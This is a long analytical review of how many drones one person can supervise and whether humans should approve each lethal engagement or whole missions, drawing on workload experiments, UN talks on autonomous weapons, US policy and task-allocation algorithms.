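### How the researchers measured workload

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The networks came from an earlier experiment in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

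The biggest gap is in visual workload, which Adams and colleagues expected to be one of the main burdens. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so they used an average from a model of the earlier task. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the bad readings with random values around the average of the good ones. Stress probably inflated the workload estimates, because it speeds up the heart and breathing, which led the software to report heavy physical work by people who were barely moving. The estimates are good enough to compare calm and busy periods within a shift, but I would not treat 60 as a precise boundary.

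### When the commanders were overloaded

Over twelve shifts the researchers collected 12,181 usable estimates, and 377 of them were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2%, though it is 3.1%. They found no underload. Four of the twelve shifts used only simulated robots in a hotel conference room because of rain.

The commander's workload was sometimes well above the average. On 16 November, the plan was to launch every robot at once for visitors and keep as many as possible moving. The launch caused traffic jams. The commander would normally have given the robots time to clear these themselves, but stepped in early because the visitors were waiting. During this 35-minute period, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16%) were in the overload range. The share fell below 5% after the visitors left.

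The longest overload came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Winds were strong, the mobile network linking the robots kept failing, and the commander was trying to direct just 30 simulated robots through a system that didn't respond properly. About half an hour later, the commander's workload stayed mostly in the normal range with more than 100 simulated robots at work. This is the study's best evidence that problems, rather than the number of robots, take up a supervisor's time.

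The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one. On one shift, the commander had to select simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff standing near the real drones. On another occasion, the commander said "we were flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

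### The staff around the commander

Several features of the exercise made the commander's job easier, including the printed tags, similar to the square barcodes on tickets, that stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and clues. A camera only has to read a tag's number and look it up in a list. The commander therefore seldom had to wonder whether a drone had recognised something correctly, unlike the commanders in the Pentagon's 2026 trial when software proposed attacking white pickups. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors could raise the workload, but nobody has measured by how much.

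Other people also did much of the work. Staff often had to change the drones' batteries by hand because each battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Somebody walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised drones. Safety spotters stood in the field, a colleague set up the computer that passed on the commander's orders, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. One team member told the commander which plays to launch, for example which building to watch, so the commander did not make all the decisions alone. Adams and colleagues describe these jobs but don't give a head count. The exercise shows that one person can command about a hundred robots, but not how many people such a swarm needs in total.

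### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Workload sensors can't show whether a supervisor knows what is going on. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge directly. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, wore a headset that displayed a model of a city centre and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in turn. The drones inspected five buildings on their own for seven minutes, but some lost their GPS signal or came too close to an obstacle, and the pilot had to help. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as which building the drones would finish next, or how many drones had stopped and why. A perfect set of answers scored 1.

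| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fleet total, calculated as output per drone multiplied by the number of drones, was clearly highest with 15 drones. But the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble had already dropped sharply at 10, while their sense of the mission as a whole hardly changed. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, so the largest fleet was running out of work, which may explain its lower output per drone more simply than overload does.

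Before the main test, Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 drones per pilot. They used a version of the formula in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. In trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. Xu and colleagues call the result an upper bound, because real drones have slower radio links and more faults, and mistakes with them have worse consequences. The result also assumes that the pilot is busy all the time. If the pilot is busy 70% of the time, the limit falls to seven drones, which is between the five that the pilots followed well and the ten at which they began to lose track. This agreement could be due to chance, because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

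With five drones, the pilots rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15, most reacted to alerts and left the rest to the software. One pilot described five drones as comfortable and ten as pushing it, and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Most experiments keep the number of drones fixed, but in practice drones fail, run out of battery and come back. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how these changes affect the person watching. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The swarm grew or shrank by two drones at a time for 16 participants, and by 4 to 16 for the other 18.

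When a clip showed slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. When it showed slightly more, they reported the same workload or a lower one. These effects were modest and disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, perhaps because a large jump made people judge the workload afresh. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but it fell after large increases and improved after large reductions.

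If this holds outside the laboratory, taking two drones away from an overloaded supervisor may not give much immediate relief. That complicates the proposal in *From One to Many* (2024) to reduce the number of robots over time. The paper found that people became more aroused as the number of active robots increased and as sessions went on. Handing over a large part of the swarm at once might work better than a slow reduction, though neither study tested this on a real mission. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most of the monitoring. A supervisor would then spend more time assigning tasks and solving unfamiliar problems, which their clips did not include.

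### Boredom, trust and taking back control

Better drones ask for help less often, which makes it harder for their supervisor to stay attentive. If each of 200 drones needs 30 seconds of help once a day, the supervisor gets about eight requests an hour and is busy 7% of the time. By the queueing calculation, this person could supervise many more drones, but people who have little to do lose track of the situation and respond badly when something happens. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust.

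Neither the field study nor the simulator study tested long, uneventful shifts supervising reliable drones, which could be routine by 2030 if the technology improves as its developers hope. The OFFSET commanders were never underloaded, and the FleetScape pilots worked for only seven minutes at a time, with problems arranged in advance.

A supervisor's trust in the drones directly affects fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can, which the older formula combines as neglect time. Supervisors who trust the drones too little interrupt ones that are doing well, while those who trust them too much leave drones in trouble. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the new model came closer. The less accurately a person estimated the robots'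 ability, the further fan-out fell below what the robots would have allowed. Training people to judge their drones accurately could therefore raise fan-out without changing the drones.

Software that advises operators can also distract them from drones that need attention. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. The operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. In the harder sessions, they took longer to notice such problems than operators whose software acted by itself unless the operator objected. The result is tentative because the experiment had so few participants, but it suggests that more advice doesn't always help.

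When the software fails, the supervisor must take over, which is slow. In the FleetScape trials, a pilot needed about 5 seconds to understand a drone's situation and another 33 to fly it out of trouble, while planning a new route took 51. Nobody was watching the other drones closely during this time, so FleetScape lets the pilot fly only one drone by hand while the rest continue, hold their position or return home. An early version turned the whole display to the selected drone, which made taking over faster, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the mission. The designers replaced this with a gentler zoom and marked the manually flown drone in yellow so that pilots would not confuse it with one on autopilot.

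With 15 drones, one pilot thought it better not to take over: "just let it go; it will be easier that way." That may well be the right choice when time is short, but the pilot is then relying on the software because there is no time to check it, which is a poor reason to trust it.

### More than finishing the mission

The OFFSET commanders completed their missions, even though their display was at times half a minute behind. That may be good enough for a search exercise. But if supervision is meant to prevent harm, a completed mission is weak evidence that it works, because good software can complete a mission even when the supervisor notices very little. Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, but not what they knew about their robots at a given moment. Xu and colleagues tested this and found that output rose while awareness of safety fell.

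A convincing test would use physical drones and include faults that the supervisor doesn't expect. It would record how many of these faults the supervisor caught, how long that took, and whether the other drones stayed safe in the meantime. It would also last for hours, with long stretches in which nothing happens. None of these studies did all of this, so there is currently much better evidence that one person can give orders to a hundred drones than that one person can catch faults in that many.

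The gap matters most for armed drones. If a person must approve each engagement and needs 30 seconds to do it properly, the same limit of 84 requests an hour applies whether the swarm has 20 drones or 2,000, even though the larger swarm can search more ground.

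## From approving each engagement to approving a mission

One way around the limit of 84 approvals an hour is mission-level supervision, in which the person approves the whole mission instead of each engagement, meaning each use of force against one target. The argument for it has four premises:

1. One person cannot judge many requests in the time available. Twenty requests at 15 seconds each take 5 minutes.
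2. Radio links can fail, so a drone may be unable to ask for approval or receive the answer.
3. The use of force needs human judgment.
4. A person can exercise that judgment before launch, by limiting the area, the duration, the type of target and the number of engagements, and by setting conditions under which the drones must stop.

From these it is supposed to follow that the person should approve the mission and leave the engagements to the drones.

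Almost no government disputes that the use of force requires human judgment. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons, called human control an important element in complying with the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate added that each state should decide what form the control takes. The other premises are more open to question, because they may show only that fewer drones should attack at once.

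### Twenty requests in five minutes

Suppose twenty drones need approval at the same moment and one person answers a request every 15 seconds. The average drone waits 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and the last one waits 5 minutes. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in those 5 minutes, so some answers may well come too late.

If each target stays in view for only a minute, one person can judge four of the twenty. The commander could then let four drones attack at a time, let the drones attack without approval, or have five people share the requests, which is still far fewer than twenty pilots. The time limit alone is no reason to prefer dropping approval to the other two options. Attacking four at a time gives up the advantage of striking from many directions at once, but a commander may sometimes accept that loss to reduce the risk of error.

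The calculation also assumes that every drone needs its own approval. In Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, one decision covered five drones because they attacked the same tank. Twenty drones used in the same way would attack four tanks and need four decisions, which take one minute. The number of approvals depends on the number of targets, and a large swarm may have only a few targets.

Fifteen seconds per request is an assumption, and probably too short for the hard cases. To tell a military pickup from a civilian one, a person may need to watch who gets in and out of it. At a minute each, 20 requests take 20 minutes. One person can handle fewer decisions when each needs more care, but software is also most likely to be wrong about those decisions.

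The time argument is strongest in defence. A ship's crew cannot choose how many missiles arrive and may have only seconds to respond, so it cannot rely on facing fewer missiles or on adding a few approvers. For this reason, navies have used guns with automatic modes against incoming missiles since the 1970s. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the moment and the number of drones, and can often go more slowly.

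### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses contact with its supervisor needs a rule for what to do next. It could fly home, circle until contact returns, continue towards a target that a person has already approved, or choose a new target itself. Only the last option gives up human approval of the target, so losing contact does not alone make it necessary to give up that approval.

Auterion's demonstration also shows how human approval can work despite jamming. The operator made the decision before the drones flew the last 200 metres, which takes 10 seconds at 20 metres a second. Jamming during those seconds would have made little difference, because the drones no longer needed anything from the operator. Searching beyond radio range for targets that nobody has seen yet is harder, because a commander must either give up some attacks or let software choose the targets.

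A lost link also weakens mission-level supervision, because it leaves only the permission given before launch. Supporters therefore cannot justify mission approval by citing lost links and also count the supervisor's power to intervene as its main safeguard. For drones out of contact, the limits set before launch have to be good enough without intervention.

### What limits can do

Diplomats have discussed much the same limits at the United Nations. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposed restricting the types of target a weapon could engage autonomously, as well as the duration, area and number of those engagements.

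Suppose a commander allows a swarm to attack tanks in one valley for 30 minutes, with no more than three engagements. Limiting the area lets the commander study its roads, houses and friendly troops beforehand. Limiting the time makes that study less likely to go out of date during the mission. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, about once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one enters during the mission is 22%. Over a four-hour mission, it would be 86%.

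The limit on target type leaves more to the software. The commander approves tanks as targets, but the software determines whether a shape under a camouflage net is a tank. The cap on engagements limits the harm if the software is wrong.

A cap on engagements is harder to apply to a swarm than to one drone, because the drones must keep a shared count. If the cap is three and a radio failure splits the swarm in two, each half could carry out three engagements. The commander could avoid this by allotting one engagement each to three particular drones before launch, but those three might not be in the right place. Stopping conditions can fail too, since an instruction to stop if civilians arrive works only if the drones can recognise civilians, or if somebody who has seen the civilians can still contact the drones.

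The UN draft would also have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. Under such a rule, a swarm could still reassign drones within the valley but could not extend the area on its own because a promising target had driven into the next valley.

Limits also need something to enforce them. In the Pentagon's trial with the white pickups, the permitted area already excluded the vehicles the software proposed, but it was the commanders who refused the attack. If mission approval is to replace their review of each attack, a separate check must block every attack outside the area, whatever the recognition software has found. The drone must also determine its position reliably.

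Some legal judgments can be made well in advance. A tank is a military object wherever it stands. But the law of war also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the expected harm depends on who is near the tank at the time. A commander can address this beforehand only by choosing a place and time where civilians are very unlikely to be present, such as an area of open sea for the next half hour. The argument for approving a mission is therefore fairly good for recognisable military equipment in an empty area. In a town, it mostly supports having fewer drones attack at once or more people check the targets.

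### A tank in Maryland and a drone in Sweden

Two cases from 2026 show the difference between letting software carry out a decision and letting it choose the target. In Auterion's demonstration, the lead drone's camera supplied the picture of the tank. Each drone then locked onto its own patch of the image and would have followed the tank if it had moved, according to InternetUA. The operator had chosen the object, the moment and the points of impact, and the software only had to guide the drones there.

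Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone selected a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. The person had chosen the place but left the choice of object to the software. If a tractor had been standing among the possible targets, the software would have had to rule it out, whereas the operator on the farm in Maryland would have seen the tractor in the picture.

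The Swedish strike shows that a drone can select and hit a target within limits a person has set. One success is little evidence of how often it would choose the wrong target, and a strike by one drone doesn't test how a swarm would perform. Still, the strike was much closer to mission-level supervision than Auterion's demonstration, even though Auterion used more drones.

Approval of each engagement and approval of a whole mission are easy to confuse in a video. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon held the first test in its Swarm Forge programme, in which a lead drone and three expendable ones attacked three mock tanks. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes the official video's narrator as saying that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking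 Defense that a single operator had designated the targets. Both statements may be true, if the drone located the tanks and the operator then chose them as targets. Whether a person approved the engagements depends only on what the operator did.

Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in the war in Ukraine, and that software helped recognise the target in hundreds of them. InternetUA reports that a representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment, and that the drones operated singly. Meier considers it a political decision whether to use the technology without a person's approval. He wants Auterion to be able to supply it on request but to stay out of the debate.

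The chair of the UN expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made a similar distinction on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, he contrasted a particular group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one formation, with a class of targets within which the weapon selects what to attack. A weapon that selects within a class counts as autonomous. By this test, the Swedish drone selected its own target and the drones in Maryland did not.

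In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone that could run the whole sequence without a person might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves every target.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The Pentagon's orchestrator contest is meant to produce software that can take orders for a whole mission. DIU (2026), the launch announcement from the Defense Innovation Unit, calls the software an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator and describes commanders using voice, text or touch to tell it what they want done. The contest opened on 13 January 2026, and companies had until 25 January to enter.

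Companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of being chosen, with harder stages over the following six months, Breaking Defense reported. Any company that failed a stage would drop out. The aim was to let a service member without special training command a group of uncrewed vehicles.

One sample order in the guidance tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A commander might speak this way to soldiers, who would know from their training and rules whether a crossing allowed them to fire or only to report it. Software would have to be given that information. A commander who approves a mission in plain language is approving the software's interpretation of it, so it would make sense for the software to show that interpretation before the drones start, for example as a marked area on a map with a list of permitted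 actions.

In the launch announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to act faster, to overwhelm adversaries. These aims conflict once events move faster than a person can follow. In the FleetScape trials, pilots began losing track of which drones were in trouble when only ten were in the air.

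The guidance for companies is more specific about lost links. The orchestrator must work when contact is intermittent, and may eventually have to run without any connection to distant computers. It must also show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach and what those vehicles will do by themselves, to prevent "false assumptions of control". A display that shows a drone as available when it is out of contact would encourage the supervisor to count on being able to stop it.

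By November the contest had produced an announcement but no public results, which the Pentagon says it will publish when the contest ends. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL working on the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, as saying that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

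The January and November announcements both leave open whether the operator must approve each engagement. An operator is at the centre of operations whether they check every target or give one order and watch, and the same software could support either role. Even a successful contest would therefore show only that one person can command a mixed group, and the Pentagon would still have to decide what that person must approve.

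### Objections and replies

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that circumstances can change after a person has given approval. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel and then returns to civilian use. A commander who approved an attack on the bus in the morning could be responsible for killing civilian passengers in the afternoon.

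People's status can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. A tank, a warship or a military radar is far less likely to become a civilian object between approval and attack. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

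A delay between human judgment and the use of force is not new, as supporters of mission approval can point out. Many missiles find their own way to a target once fired, and a sea mine explodes long after the crew that laid it has left. But a missile usually strikes within seconds or minutes, and it attacks only once. The situation has much more opportunity to change while a swarm searches for an hour and attacks twenty times.

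Mines are a poor precedent for lenient rules for drones. Most states have banned mines designed to be set off by people, largely because they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and remain dangerous for years. A treaty protocol on the mines that remain legal has rules on recording their locations and on making some of them self-destruct or deactivate. Governments dealt with the delay between laying a mine and its explosion partly by limiting place and time. This supports similar limits for drones, but it doesn't show that any delay is acceptable.

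Another objection is that people cannot intervene in events they cannot follow. If twenty drones attack within a minute, a supervisor may understand what went wrong only after the last explosion. The supervisor then has a veto but no time to use it, and may become someone to blame rather than a safeguard. The awareness experiments described earlier give this objection some support, although none involved real attacks.

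The December draft from the UN talks called for states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. The revised September text required only that these could be understood. In den Bosch explained the change at the meeting on 3 September, saying that understanding itself is difficult to ensure (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, meeting transcript).

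Supporters can answer that a good mission plan should not depend on quick reactions. The drones could stop by themselves when they run out of time, use up their allowance of attacks, or lose contact. The GGE on LAWS accepted something close to this in its draft, which allowed either timely deactivation or a mechanism for the weapon to disable itself. Such safeguards work for events that somebody foresaw, but a timer would not go off because a school bus took an unexpected detour into the valley.

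Supporters of mission approval can also argue that well-set limits may be stricter than hurried approvals. Twenty decisions at 15 seconds each amount to five minutes of thought, often under stress. A commander who spends an hour on one valley beforehand, with fresh pictures and a lawyer, may prevent more mistakes than an operator who taps "approve" twenty times. That is a strong reason to set limits carefully but a weaker reason to drop approval of each engagement, because the commander studies the place, while the operator checks the object in front of the drone. When there is time, a force can do both.

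Critics also worry that it would be unclear who was responsible for a mistake. Suppose a swarm with an approved mission had attacked one of the white pickups inside the permitted area. The commander set a lawful mission, the engineers trained the software on other vehicles, and an official accepted it for service, so each could blame the others. A criminal conviction usually requires proof that a particular person intended the harm or knowingly took the risk. That might be impossible to prove here, even though the state would still be responsible.

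*Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN experts from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. That principle prevents a commander from simply blaming the drone, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

A mission order could make this easier because it records who allowed what, where and for how long. A record of twenty quick approvals shows who pressed the button but little about why. The mission record is useful only if it includes how the software interpreted the order as well as the commander's words. It should also identify the version of the recognition software and the person who judged it good enough for that mission.

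### What the rules require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each engagement. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon and the situation, so approving a mission might be enough at sea but not in a town.

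The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can still stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, Auterion's drones were semi-autonomous in Maryland, while the Swedish drone would be autonomous. Autonomous weapons that use physical force generally need an extra review by senior officials, and semi-autonomous ones do not.

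Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for further instructions. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets when they lost contact, so a force that wanted drones to do this had to treat them as autonomous weapons from the beginning.

The directive is a policy, not a treaty, so the Pentagon can revise it without other countries' consent. In 2026 it announced plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command would change who runs such weapons, but creating it would not in itself change the requirement for human judgment.

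The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules than either the directive or the UN experts' text. In August 2026 it joined the UN secretary-general in calling for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. If states made these proposals law, the rules could allow a commander to approve a mission against tanks, but not one against any vehicle that might be carrying soldiers.

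States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The group's December 2025 draft included a call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and would have limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By August 2026 the limit to military objects had been removed, and the Red Cross was asking for a version of it to be restored.

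The draft of 3 September 2026 recognised that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during a weapon's use. Limits set before launch could clearly be part of such control, but the draft also required people to judge which measures were necessary to comply with the law. The chair had by then removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons, because some states thought its wording was too much like a treaty and he feared that softer wording would weaken existing obligations.

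The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Turkey's statement before the adoption shows how broadly the text can be read. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, which is very close to the argument for mission-level supervision. Austria, which wants binding rules, regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

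In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, mainly because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

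The compromise gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". States will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until it has been drafted. Thöni's government called the compromise a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

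Even a new binding protocol to the convention would enter into force only six months after twenty states had accepted it, and would apply only to states that accept it. If the experts finish on schedule in late 2028, a protocol could just about be in force by the end of 2030, but the United States and Russia could decline to join. Until then, each government decides under the existing law of war whether one person may approve a mission instead of each engagement.

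## How a swarm shares out tasks and avoids collisions

When a person approves a whole mission, software decides which drone does what and how the drones avoid collisions. The difficulty depends less on the number of drones than on how their jobs are connected. A computer can match a hundred drones to a hundred separate jobs almost instantly, but it may never find the best plan for twenty drones whose jobs depend on one another.

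### Matching drones to jobs

Suppose the rescuers looking for the missing hiker have divided the valley into 100 patches, have a drone for each, and want to keep the total flying time as short as possible. The number of ways to pair drones with patches has 158 digits, so no computer can try them all. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of drones. For 100 drones that is on the order of a million steps, which a phone's processor can do in a fraction of a second.

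A simpler "greedy" method repeatedly assigns the shortest flight still available, but the total flight time can be much longer than necessary. Suppose drone A is 1 minute from the north patch and 2 minutes from the south patch, while drone B is 2 minutes from the north patch and 10 from the south. The greedy method sends A north, which leaves B with the 10-minute flight, for a total of 11 minutes. Sending A south and B north would total only 4 minutes. Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, note that the greedy total can exceed the best one by any amount, and that an earlier paper on robot teams wrongly assumed the two were always equal.

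Some jobs need several drones. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that watching a building from outside took five drones in the OFFSET exercises, one for each side and one for the roof. The best allocation is easy to compute if there are enough drones for every building, but if there are too few and flying time is limited, the software must choose which buildings to leave out. Aziz and colleagues proved that this choice is NP-hard once every job needs three or more drones. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the computing time becoming impractical as the problem grows, and most experts believe that none exists.

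A time limit can cause the same difficulty with a single drone. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Cooperation with Task Precedence Relationships* (2022) shows that when some jobs must come before others, such as finding the hiker before dropping a blanket, choosing the most valuable jobs that fit into the available time is NP-hard even for one robot. Sixty possible jobs allow about a billion billion selections. A drone that must return to charge faces this choice on every flight. It also has to put its stops in order, and 20 patches can be visited in more than two billion billion different orders. *Collaborative Scheduling of Time-dependent UAVs,Vehicles and Workers for Crowdsensing in Disaster Response* (2025) argues that scheduling drones after a disaster remains NP-hard even if they never need to recharge.

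NP-hard problems are often easier to solve in practice than you would expect from these numbers. If each of the 60 jobs takes a whole number of minutes, the battery lasts 20 minutes and the flights between jobs take no time, a program can find the best selection by filling in a table of 1,200 entries. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, the theorem rules out a method that is fast in every case, but a rescue team only needs a good plan for its own valley.

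### When no drone has the whole picture

These calculations assume that one computer has the locations of all the drones and jobs. In a decentralised search, each drone has only the data from its own sensors and its neighbours' messages. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this makes planning far harder.

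If a single planner always knows the exact situation, a plan lists an action for each situation, and a computer can find the best plan fairly quickly. If the planner has only partial information, the plan must cover every possible history of observations. A drone that sees either a warm spot or nothing each minute could have any of 1,024 histories after ten minutes, and the number doubles with every further minute. But a single planner can still work out the best action for each history separately.

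Two drones that cannot share what they have seen lose this advantage. Suppose drone A has seen a warm spot and could leave its patch for a closer look. Whether it should depends on what drone B will do next, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know that. The designer therefore has to choose both drones' instructions together, covering every possible history for each drone. If a drone can make one of two observations and take one of two actions each minute, the number of complete instruction sets for that drone on a ten-minute mission has 616 digits.

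Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, which may double with each small increase in the size of the problem. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately, a limit that has not been proved for NP-hard problems in general. In the worst case, an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

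The proof uses a puzzle about floor tiles. Two agents each learn a random position on a floor and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. A judge then checks that the two tiles match if the positions are the same and fit together if the positions are adjacent. The agents can be sure of passing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the entire floor. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two positions on a floor of more than a million tiles, so even a short mission can require an enormous plan.

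In theory, radio can remove this extra difficulty, because a channel that shares every observation with everyone turns the decentralised problem back into a centralised one (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication did not reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The two findings are probably compatible, because drones with a limited channel must also work out what to send and when.

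Drones can still search a valley well, because Bernstein and colleagues' theorem is about finding the best possible plan in the hardest cases. Goldman and Zilberstein identified easier classes of problem, including some useful ones that a computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time. These are easier because the agents have a clear goal and barely affect each other's movements and observations. Drones searching separate patches come close to this, since one drone's flight doesn't move another or change what the other's camera sees. Drones carrying a heavy load together don't, because each one's movement affects the others through the load.

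Approximate plans have limits too. For jobs that need up to five drones each, a simple greedy method is guaranteed to complete at least a sixth as many jobs as the best plan, and Aziz and colleagues found a way to raise this to a third. They also proved that, if NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, as experts believe, such guarantees must get worse as jobs need more drones. Typical results can be much better than these minimums.

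### Auctions

Drones can share out jobs without a central computer by bidding for them. The best-known method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In the valley, it would work like this:

1. Each drone calculates how much each patch would add to its score, for example the chance of finding the hiker there, reduced for a long flight. It puts the best patch on its list and bids that amount. It then recalculates for its new route and adds the next patch, until the list is full.
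2. Neighbouring drones exchange the highest bids they know of and who made them.
3. If another drone has bid more for a patch, the loser drops that patch and every patch it added later, because those bids assumed a route through the lost one.
4. The drones fill the gaps with new bids and repeat the process until no list changes.

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones end up with task lists that don't conflict, even if they start with different information. The total score is at least half the best possible, according to the MIT thesis *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*.

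The guarantee holds only if a patch never becomes more valuable to a drone because of the other patches on its list. This is usually true in a search, because a longer list leaves less time for the next patch, but not when one job makes another more useful, as when a blanket is useful only if the same drone also brings a radio. The drones must also be able to share their bids. The network may change during the auction, but the links available over each limited period must together connect the whole group.

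Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated what happens when this second condition fails. Groups of 6 to 16 simulated drones delivered medicine and food after a disaster, with a deadline for each delivery. Each drone could communicate only with drones within 250 metres. The table gives the results for 10 drones and 30 deliveries. "Wasted flight" is the distance drones flew towards jobs that then went to another drone.

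| Method | Radio contact | Deliveries made on time | Wasted flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction before take-off | all drones | 82% | none |
| Bundle auction before take-off | within 250 m | 59% | none |
| Bundle auction repeated in flight | within 250 m | 71% | 55 km |
| Fixed territories | within 250 m | 72% | 77 km |
| Liu and Zhang's method | within 250 m | 79% | 45 km |

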